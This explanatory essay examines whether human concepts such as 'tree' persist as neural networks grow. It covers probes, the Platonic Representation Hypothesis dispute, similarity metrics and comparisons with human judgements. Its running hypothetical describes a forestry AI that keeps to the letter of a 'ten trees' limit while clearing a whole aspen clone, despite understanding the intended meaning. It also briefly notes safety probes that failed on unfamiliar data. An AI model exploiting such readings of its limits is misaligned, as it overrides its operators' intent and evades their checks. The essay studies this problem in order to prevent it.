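# Do human concepts survive inside larger and superhuman neural networks?

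## What it means for a concept to persist, and why a goal's limits depend on it

People who give an artificial intelligence (AI) system a goal usually limit that goal using human concepts, such as a maximum amount of money to spend or a building to stay out of. A concept here means a category or quantity, such as "tree" or "money", that sorts cases and helps a learner predict or act. Neural networks, the trained systems behind most current AI, form their own categories during training, and these may change as a network gets larger, trains for longer or becomes better than people at a task. If a human concept does not persist through such changes, a limit that relies on it may no longer mean what the people who set it intended.

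Suppose a forestry company tells an AI system to fell at most ten trees. "At most ten trees" is a goal bound, a limit that forms part of the goal. To obey it, the system has to connect the word "trees" to something in its world model, which is whatever it uses to predict its surroundings. Its first world model is simple and counts trunks. This works in a spruce plantation because every tree has one trunk and a felled spruce does not grow back, so the system stops after felling ten trees.

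The company then trains the system further, and its world model becomes richer, meaning that it distinguishes more states of the world. One new distinction concerns aspens. The U.S. Forest Service page *Pando* describes a stand of aspen in central Utah that grew from a single seed, covers 106 acres and is probably the largest organism ever found. The page counts "over 40,000 individual trees" in the stand but also calls the whole stand "the Pando Tree". Utah State University's *First Comprehensive Assessment of Pando Aspen Clone Reveals Critical Threats* gives more than 47,000 genetically identical stems from one underground parent. Cutting the stems does not kill an aspen. *Vegetative regeneration* (Schier, Jones and Winokur, 1985) cites a survey of mature Utah aspen after clear-cutting, in which 92% of the new shoots came from the roots, 7% from the root collars and 1% from the stumps.

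"Ten trees" now has at least four readings. It can mean ten trunks. It can mean ten organisms, in which case the system may clear all of Pando and count it as one tree. It can mean ten trees killed, in which case clearing Pando may count as zero, because the roots send up new shoots. Or it can mean a net loss of ten standing trunks by some date, in which case the system can keep cutting as long as regrowth keeps pace. All four set the same limit in the spruce plantation, so the company could test the system there for years without learning which one it had installed. None of the four is a mistake about trees, since a forester might have reason to use any of them.

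The richer system can still count trees the old way, by trunk. If someone asks what the company meant by "ten trees", it may well answer correctly, since predicting what people mean is part of predicting the world. But answering correctly doesn't ensure that the system follows that meaning when it fells trees. Further training can leave the answer intact while the limit on felling comes to depend on the number of organisms. Similarly, a tax adviser can know exactly what the legislature intended and still file under another reading that it failed to rule out.

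The undated essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) states that, in general, an agent's goals are defined in terms of its world model. A system that maximises paperclips must therefore have paperclips in its model. Nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably pursue whatever a given representation refers to. Alignment researchers call the severe case, in which an agent's improved model no longer contains the things its goal refers to, an "ontological crisis". The aspen case is milder because trees remain in the model, and the only change is that there is now more than one way to count them.

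### Directions and probes

A neural network's counterpart to the word "tree" must lie somewhere in its numbers. The network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that is its representation of the input. In Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 numbers per word or word fragment. The list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept can then be a direction in the space. As the point moves along that direction, the concept applies more strongly or, if it is a quantity, increases. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks generally store concepts this way. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the hypothesis as saying that concepts form linear subspaces, which are lines, planes and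 their higher-dimensional counterparts.

To look for such a direction, researchers train a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, kept the network fixed and trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), at each layer. Here h is the layer's representation, W and b are weights and constants that the probe learns from labelled examples, and softmax turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities. To predict a quantity rather than a category, researchers use a regression probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

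Take a layer with only two activations, x and y, and four photographs of woodland.

| Trees in the photograph | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.1 |

Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared error, gives trees = 5 + 1·x + 10·y. This formula predicts the number of trees exactly in all four photographs. Its weights (1, 10) are the probe's direction, and a researcher who stopped here would report that the layer represents the number of trees.

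### Reading a concept and using it

Suppose the later layers of this network use x but not y. The network's behaviour then depends only on whether there are few trees or many. The probe still recovers the exact count, but its direction runs almost entirely along y. Pushing the representation one unit along that direction changes x by only about 0.1, so the output barely changes.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why a well-fitting probe tends to go wrong in this manner. When the activations do not correlate with one another, as x and y do not, the weight on each is

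w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights; ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. For x this gives 4/4 = 1, and for y it gives 0.1/0.01 = 10. The fainter the activation, the more the division inflates any slight correlation it has with the target. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.8 and about 0.1. The direction swings round to x, and the predictions get worse, at roughly 3.4, 3.4, 6.6 and 6.6 trees.

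The same trade-off appeared in both networks that Emneby and colleagues tested. The first was a toy network that predicts the next symbol from a process with three hidden states, for which one can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would believe. The unpenalised probe read those beliefs about forty times more accurately than the penalised one, but pushing along its direction had almost no effect on the output. Pushing along the penalised probe's direction changed the output mostly as theory predicts. The second network was Llama-2-7B, probed for people's years of birth. The researchers swapped the component along a probe's direction between two names and checked whether the predicted decade followed. The error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no swap, and 7.1 with the penalised probe, so even the better direction gave only partial control. An ordinary test on fresh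 names would have exposed the bad probe in Llama, where its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. A similar test would have missed the bad probe in the toy network, because it also read unseen sequences well. The result covers only regression probes and a single, older language model, while most probing in practice uses classifiers.

A probe's high accuracy can mislead for other reasons too. Some of the information is already in the input, and almost any processing leaves it readable. Alain and Bengio found that on images of handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can also memorise labels. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a control in which Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task. The difference was usually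 large for linear probes but often small for more flexible ones. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy also trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the representations.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe can find a count where a network no longer uses it, and largely miss one where the network does. Huang and Chang trained an image model until it counted one to ten black shapes on a grid without error. They then ran it on two pictures, copied the activations at one shape's position from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe read the total from those positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe read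 the total poorly, but copying a shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from one to two, even though the one-shape picture already contained that same shape. They tested 20 pairs of pictures and call their account of the mechanism preliminary.

Another way to test whether a network uses a concept is to delete it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an early language model from Google. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model needed that property to predict words. Belinkov contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's representations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, so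 some probes do find what a network uses. But accuracy alone does not identify those probes, because many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

### Four questions about one concept

"Does the concept survive?" runs together four questions, and the forestry company needs an answer to each.

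Probes can help test whether a network still represents a concept, provided that the experimenter also runs them on an untrained network and on random labels. Any richer model that handles forests at all probably represents trunk counts, so finding them there is only weak reassurance. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, given the middle layers of Huang and Chang's network.

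To test whether a concept can be located in a new model by starting from the old one, researchers can take the old model's probe, or a steering vector (a direction added to a representation to push behaviour towards a concept), and apply it to the new model. They often do this through a stitching map, a linear or affine function that turns one model's representations into the other's. The concept can be located this way if the old direction works in the new model without new labels. Training a fresh probe does not test this, because it needs fresh labels, and people would have to decide again what counts as, for example, a tree.

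Only tests on unfamiliar cases can show whether a concept has kept the same extension, the set of cases to which it applies. The informative cases are those where the candidate readings give different answers, such as aspen groves. Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes that detected malicious requests almost perfectly on data like their training data but failed badly on other collections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects the difficulty to an old problem in philosophy. If a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state as a dog, correlation cannot settle whether the state stands for "dog" or for "dog, or horse in poor light". Likewise, correlation cannot separate "trunk" from "organism" in the spruce plantation, where each trunk is one organism. The paper turns to theories on which a state's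 content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

To find out whether the concept governs what the system does, researchers have to intervene by swapping, adding or deleting part of a representation and watching the relevant behaviour. A direction that changes the system's stated tree count may not affect its felling, so the company would want to raise the internal trunk count to ten, hold the number of organisms fixed, and see whether the system stops felling. Even a concept that governs behaviour perfectly won't enforce the intended limit if its extension has shifted. A system governed by a count of organisms will clear Pando, because Pando's many trunks belong to one organism.

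### Three comparisons, and what to expect of them

Some studies of these questions compare small models with large ones. Scale, the size of a network and of its training, differs from capability, which is how well the network performs, though the two tend to rise together. Separately trained models share no coordinates (the seventh activation in one has nothing to do with the seventh in the other), so researchers must either compare patterns of similarity among inputs or fit a map between the two models' activations. Other studies follow one model before and after more training, which is closest to the forestry company's situation. In that case, researchers can apply the old probe directly and check whether it is still accurate.

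Studies that compare models with people usually start from human judgements, such as which pictures belong together, or from quantities that experts have defined, as with AlphaZero, a program that learnt chess by playing against itself. These studies test whether the network had the researchers' chosen concept in the first place. A finding from one kind of comparison need not hold for others. For example, two large networks may share a category that no person has. A network may also sort pictures as people do both before and after training, even though the direction in its activations that produces the sorting has changed.

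The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different capable learners to much the same high-level concepts, so a better forestry system would still have our concept of a tree. The opposing view is that human concepts suit human needs and limits, and a more capable learner will outgrow them.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts, by argument rather than experiment, that everyday perceptual concepts such as trees will stay roughly as they are, while theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics will be replaced by stranger ones. Aspens don't fit this division neatly. Trees are everyday things, yet researchers didn't recognise Pando, a stand of aspens, as a single organism until the 1970s, and geneticists confirmed it only later.

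## Whether networks grow more alike as they get larger

If the structure of the world leads capable learners to the same concepts, separately trained networks should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is already happening. They hypothesize that networks with different objectives and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained only on images and others only on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to a network's training data. If the hypothesis is right, the forestry company can study how today's good networks represent trees and expect its next, larger system to represent them in much the same way.

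Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks can also express more functions, so if one representation is best, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large networks from fitting the same data in different, complicated ways. The argument from many tasks applies only to broadly trained systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality, so the hypothesis gives less reason to expect convergence from a system such as a program that only plays chess.

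They also prove convergence for an idealised world. In this world events follow one another in time, and each kind of data records every event in a one-to-one way, so no two events look the same in a photograph or read the same in a caption. A contrastive learner learns to tell observations that occurred close together from observations drawn at random. It arrives at representations in which the similarity of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

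log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. One-to-one recording leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a learner that sees images and a learner that reads text end up with the same similarities. Real captions are not like this, because they leave things out. "An aspen grove in Utah" fits thousands of photographs with different numbers of trunks. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not strictly cover such cases, and they suggest that the information two kinds of data have in common puts a cap on how far networks can agree.

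### Two similarity scores

Testing the hypothesis requires a score for how alike two representations are. Since separately trained networks share no coordinates, the usual scores compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) does this with each input's closest neighbours. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs that lie closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. With n inputs,

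mKNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. A score of 1 means that they agree on every neighbour.

Take five photographs, k = 2, and two small networks that represent each photograph by a single number.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 0 | 0 | pine, aspen | pine, aspen | 2 of 2 |
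| Pine | 1 | 1 | spruce, aspen | spruce, aspen | 2 of 2 |
| Aspen | 3 | 6 | pine, spruce | hazel, pine | 1 of 2 |
| Hazel bush | 7 | 7 | aspen, lamp post | aspen, lamp post | 2 of 2 |
| Lamp post | 12 | 12 | hazel, aspen | hazel, aspen | 2 of 2 |

The overlap is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.9. The networks differ only on the aspen, which is among the conifers in network A and next to the hazel in network B.

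Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, however far apart, and takes account of how similar they are. Let K be the table of inner products between network A's representations of every two inputs, and L the same table for network B. Centring the tables, which means subtracting averages so that only differences among inputs count, gives K̄ and L̄. Then

CKA = tr(K̄L̄) / √(tr(K̄K̄) · tr(L̄L̄)),

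where tr(K̄L̄) multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one network's representations or rescaling them all by the same factor does not change it. When each input has a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers, which here comes to 0.93.

Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred mKNN partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. That is a sensible reason, but they settled on mKNN as their main score after CKA had given a weak result.

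### The evidence for convergence in 2024

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 image models using mKNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. It groups the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve, and models in the stronger groups resembled one another more. The groups are based on capability, not size, and they also differ in other ways. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks of a single design, each trained on its own collection of real or synthetic images, so the weaker models may have differed from one another because of their training data.

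Later studies revisit an experiment that compares image models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The image model represents each picture, the language model represents its caption, and mKNN with k = 10 measures how many of the pair's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. The researchers did not know which layers should match, so they scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Agreement with image models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

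The agreement was small in absolute terms. The best score was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared on average only 1.6 of each picture's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with most of the differences unexplained. Longer captions raised the scores, as expected if missing information had lowered them.

### How a score can rise without any likeness

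*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Width and depth each add to the score.

The CKA score that two unrelated networks get by chance tends to rise with their width, the number of activations in a layer. Suppose each network has d activations that vary independently with variance 1, and a researcher compares the networks on n inputs. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every activation of one network and every activation of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but in a finite sample each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1), so the d² of them add up to about d²/(n − 1). The denominator grows only in proportion to d, which makes the chance level roughly d/n. This approximation holds only when d is well below n,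 since CKA cannot exceed 1. In the image-caption experiment, d/n runs from 0.19 to 8. Activations in real networks correlate with one another, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but the same trend tends to hold.

Comparing networks by their most similar pair of layers can make deeper networks look more alike by chance. Two networks with L_A and L_B layers have M = L_A × L_B pairs, and the highest of many chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess is at most proportional to √(log M). Two networks with 2 layers each have 4 pairs, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384, so √(log M) rises from about 1.2 to 3.1. When they simulated layers of pure noise, the best CKA was higher for 128 layers than for 2.

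mKNN is much less exposed to width. If network B's neighbours were random, B would be picking k of the n − 1 other inputs, so each of network A's neighbours would have a chance of k/(n − 1) of being among them. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, so the best score of Huh and colleagues was some sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers. In the example with five photographs the chance level is 2/4 = 0.5, and the 0.9 looks a good deal less impressive.

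For image and language models, Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration, which compares a score with the scores that the same procedure gives on mismatched data.

1. Compute the score exactly as the study will report it, including the search over layers. Call the result s.
2. Shuffle the captions among the pictures at random, using the same shuffle for every layer, and run the whole computation again, including the search.
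3. Repeat the second step K times. In their simulations Gröger and colleagues used K = 200.
4. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the real one in order from lowest to highest, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ. If the two models are unrelated, the real score exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Calibration can remove an apparent trend toward convergence. Suppose a small language model scores 0.50 against an image model and a large one scores 0.60. If the threshold is 0.375 for the small model and 0.50 for the large one, both calibrated scores are 0.2.

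Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-caption experiment on 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. They computed how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability rank. Calibration cut this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible. For mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that global similarity mostly does not grow with capability but that agreement on neighbours does. A score that counts only close pairs, and takes account of how close they are, showed no agreement after calibration. So the networks' representations increasingly match in which inputs are near one another, but not in the distances between them.

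The narrower claim, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, is called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies it, because networks that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero. These figures describe how similarity changes as models improve, so two models can be quite similar, after calibration, without becoming more so.

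### What happens on larger test sets

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours goes very deep. In a test set of only 1,024 pictures, the closest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two networks will both pick it. In a set of millions, the networks can reasonably choose different neighbours. The image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make of car.

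To see how much this matters, they kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries and searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. The models were DINOv2, an image model from Meta trained without captions, and OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model.

| Pictures searched | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 | Chance level, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
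| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

The two models share on average 1.35 of ten neighbours in the small set, but about one neighbour for every twelve or thirteen pictures in the large set. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is still far above chance, but point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Many of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-copies of the query that their filter had missed.

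Two language models of different sizes, or two image models, kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same enlarged sets, so the number of pictures alone does not explain the disagreement between language and image models. When Koepke and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the captions at about 500 words each, overlaps were higher but still fell as the set grew. The overlap stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the set's size. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024 pictures, so Koepke and colleagues interpret the "local" agreement that survived calibration as agreement about broad categories.

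The link with capability also depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared. With a million pictures, stronger language models agreed better with DINOv2 when k was 1% of the set, but not when k was 10. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test on 55 language models and found that agreement with DINOv2 levelled off among the newer ones, rather than continuing to rise with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. Because they kept the image model fixed, they cannot rule out that agreement would go on rising if both kinds of model grew together.

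A further test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, and a score called representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two networks' lists of pairwise distances. With captions of up to 500 words, image and language models agreed 83–92% as much as two image models did by CKA, but only 51–58% as much by RSA. Nearly all of what they shared lay along three broad directions of variation. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion somewhat less well. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine distinctions remain, RSA reached 77–85% of the level for two image models, higher than for the whole collection.

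The forestry company should mostly care about comparisons within one kind of data, because it will probably train a larger version of its system on the same kind of data. These results are more encouraging. Six language models from different families agreed closely on fine distinctions within ImageNet classes, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. But in the large sets, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so they can disagree on nearly two thirds of the closest neighbours.

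### Spanning trees and the strength of a test

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to comparing mKNN with CKA for another reason. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference in results could come from either property. The researchers therefore built a global score that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the least total length. The score is the fraction of these links that the two networks' trees share.

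In the example with five photographs, both networks have the same four links (spruce to pine, pine to aspen, aspen to hazel, hazel to lamp post), so the score is 4/4 = 1, even though the aspen has moved. To bring distances back in, You and colleagues scale each network's distances by their 90th percentile and give every shared link the weight

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are the scaled lengths of the link in the two networks and τ, which here has nothing to do with the threshold in null calibration, sets how much mismatch the score tolerates. The 90th percentile happens to be the same in both networks of the example. With τ = 1, the link from aspen to hazel, of length 4 in A and 1 in B, gets weight 0.25. The link from pine to aspen, of length 2 in A and 5 in B, gets 0.4. The score drops to 0.66. With τ = 0.01 both weights are practically zero and the score is 0.5.

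Across image and language models, neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap both remained after calibration and generally rose with capability. When distances had to match more closely, both scores fell and the trend flattened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs go together, locally and globally, but much less on distances. Their strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, should count for little, because a mismatch of 0.01% already cuts a link's weight to 37%, and two separately trained networks can't be expected to match that closely. The milder settings are more informative.

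*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies reach different conclusions because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. Networks that agree on all distances also agree on the order of the distances, and networks that agree on the order have the same neighbour sets. The reverse does not hold, because if one network stretches its distances without changing their order, every neighbour set stays the same but CKA can fall. Spanning trees also follow from the order of all distances, but neighbour sets and spanning trees do not determine each other. The Lattice Representation Hypothesis takes its name from the mathematical term for this kind of arrangement. On this hypothesis, what two networks share is given by the set of tests they pass, and the training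 procedure and objective help decide which tests separately trained networks pass reliably. Under the Platonic hypothesis, networks would agree on the strongest test, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues then re-examined each study, and their most consequential finding concerns the calibration of CKA. The chance level of the maximum CKA over layers rises with the effective number of independent activations, and they argue that this alone can reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of single models, without comparing image and language models. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend with size kept its sign. LLaMA-1 comes in only four sizes, so a trend within that family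 rests on very few points. Still, the result undercuts the inference that networks do not converge globally if the CKA trend vanishes, and Shi and colleagues regard the question as open.

They attribute the collapse on larger test sets at least partly to the size of the sets, because a query's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of millions than in a set of a thousand. When they held the ratio of neighbours to set size constant, the overlap stayed nearly stable. Koepke and colleagues reported the same stability, so the two groups disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. The same-modality comparison supports Koepke and colleagues' main point, that image models and language models disagree about close neighbours. If set size alone explained the collapse, the overlap between two language models would also have fallen to almost nothing,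 and it did not.

Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models that Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two networks shared, so the spanning-tree score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. The networks shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with size. This weakens the claim that convergence is partly global.

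The hypothesis about tests of different strength is partly a matter of definition, and its empirical part is less certain. Shi and colleagues proved results about how training affects two simple mathematical models, and preregistered experiments on those models confirmed the main predictions. But experiments on trained networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions contradicted several of these predictions.

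After two years of dispute, the evidence shows that image and language models agree on broad categories far more than chance would produce. This agreement rises with capability, at least up to the models of 2024. Its cause is harder to settle. Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data should produce agreement on categories, and Huh and colleagues themselves list AI researchers' preference for human-like systems as another possible source of convergence. The networks might agree because they all learn from what people write and photograph, in which case their agreement would not show that a system trained in some other way would divide up the world similarly.

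### Networks that predict the results of actions

Most of this evidence concerns networks that describe pictures or predict text. A system that acts in the world, such as one that fells trees, also has to predict what its actions will do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for convergence in small networks that make such predictions. Each network has a frozen image model, which turns a camera frame into features, and a predictor, which uses recent features and actions to predict the features of the next frame. Li and colleagues kept the predictor design the same and compared four sizes of DINOv2, two other transformer image models (SigLIP and MAE), and an older convolutional network (ResNet). They trained the predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze, a block to push and a rope.

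They chose the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 as the reference, because it planned most reliably, and tracked its mKNN with the others over ten passes through the training data. The predictors on SigLIP and MAE grew more like the reference in most environments. Those on the larger DINOv2 models resembled it from early on, and the one on ResNet stayed near its low starting level. After one pass, the predictors were usually less alike than the image models' own features, but they often grew more alike by the tenth, especially those built on transformer-based models. So the likeness did not simply come from the image models, and training on the same dynamics seems to have pulled the predictors together. Up to fifty passes, the ordering of the models stayed broadly the same, though the scores did not rise steadily.

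Li and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet and the rest to architecture. Low capability could also explain it, because the ResNet version was by far the worst planner, succeeding in 26% of the block-pushing trials against 90% for the reference. Under the Platonic hypothesis, a weak model should differ most from the others. But among the other models, similarity to the reference and planning skill were not closely related. In the maze, the predictor on the second-smallest DINOv2 succeeded 72% of the time and the one on SigLIP 100%, yet the DINOv2 version was more similar to the reference. The larger DINOv2 models did not plan consistently better than the smallest one, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of scale. Li and colleagues also connected parts of two predictors through small trained adapters and found that several of the combined systems could still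 plan.

### What shared neighbours leave open about a concept's edges

If the forestry company's old and new systems agree on which photographs resemble one another, the photographs closest to a typical spruce in the old system will mostly be closest to it in the new one. A category as broad as "tree" will probably remain a recognisable group.

The company's limit depends on cases near the edge of the group, and the scores are weak evidence about those cases. Suppose that, in the example with five photographs, "tree" covers whatever lies within four units of the pine. In network A, the spruce, the pine and the aspen are trees. In network B, the aspen lies five units from the pine, so it doesn't count as a tree and a limit on felling trees no longer protects it. mKNN is still 0.9, CKA is 0.93 and the spanning trees are identical. The change would be even harder to notice in a realistic test,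 because mKNN is an average over inputs. If only one picture in 1,024 gets different neighbours, the score falls by less than 0.001.

A similarity score can also miss the loss of a quantity. In the earlier example of a network with two activations, x distinguished photographs with few trees from photographs with many, and the much fainter y was needed for the exact count. If a larger network keeps x and drops y, every photograph still has the same nearest neighbour by ordinary distance, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1, and CKA is 0.999997. But the larger network can no longer distinguish two trees from four, or six from eight, so it cannot apply a limit of seven trees, which would have worked in the smaller network.

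Perfect agreement between two networks would not settle what their shared structure represents. In discussing the Platonic hypothesis in particular, Landau and Keren argue that similarity between two networks is compatible with the modest claim that large training sets produce similar and useful internal structures. Two forestry systems could arrange every photograph identically, yet one system's later layers could stop the saw at ten trunks and the other's at ten organisms. Comparing the arrangements would not reveal this difference, because it lies in how each system uses them.

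## Whether larger networks grow more like people

Networks may agree with one another and still differ from people, so the forestry company also needs to know whether larger systems are more like the foresters who wrote the limit. Researchers compare networks with people by asking people which things are alike, checking whether a network makes the same mistakes or reacts to the same distortions as people do, or trying to predict recorded brain activity from the network's representations.

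### Object categories

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used 1.46 million such choices, made by 5,301 people about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. To get a network's choice, they computed the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures, which is the cosine of the angle between the network's representations of them. The network's odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair.

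Suppose a network has one activation that tracks height and another that tracks broad leaves.

| Plant | Height | Broad leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 3 | 0 |
| Aspen | 2 | 2 |
| Hazel bush | 1 | 3 |

The similarity is 0.71 for spruce and aspen, 0.89 for aspen and hazel, and 0.32 for spruce and hazel. Aspen and hazel are the most similar pair, so the network's odd one out is the spruce, whereas a forester thinking of trees would pick the hazel. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. People disagree about cases such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of choices.

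Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between a model's number of parameters (its adjustable weights) and how often it matched people. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs hardly mattered either, with a correlation of 0.10. Changing a model's training objective changed its score substantially, while different designs trained on the same objective scored about the same. Models trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, matched people better. But among the models trained on pictures with text, those that classified ImageNet more accurately matched people less.

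The researchers then fitted a linear map W to part of the human data. Writing S_ab for the similarity of pictures a and b after the map, they modelled the choice among three pictures as

p(a and b are the closest pair) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)],

and adjusted W to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. In the example, a map that halves the broad-leaf activation is enough. The three similarities become 0.89, 0.87 and 0.55, and the hazel is now the odd one out. The map added no information about the plants and only changed how much each activation counts.

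Fitted maps improved agreement on new pictures and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The best models all reached 60–61.5%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap. Food and animals were easy to recover from the models' representations, while sports equipment and royal objects were harder.

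These scores mostly concern broad categories. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), a follow-up by Muttenthaler and colleagues, notes that the three pictures in each trial are chosen at random, so people mostly separate groups such as animals and tools. Three random objects will seldom include two borderline trees, so this test, like the similarity scores for pairs of networks, gives weak evidence about where a category's edges lie.

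Psychologists have studied such edges since the 1970s by asking people how good an example of a category something is. People rate a robin as a typical bird and a Band-Aid as a doubtful piece of clothing. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three of these studies and compared the ratings with more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used k-means, which groups points around nearby centres, to sort the models' word representations into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groupings. All the models beat chance, and their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, equalling or beating models a hundred times its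 size.

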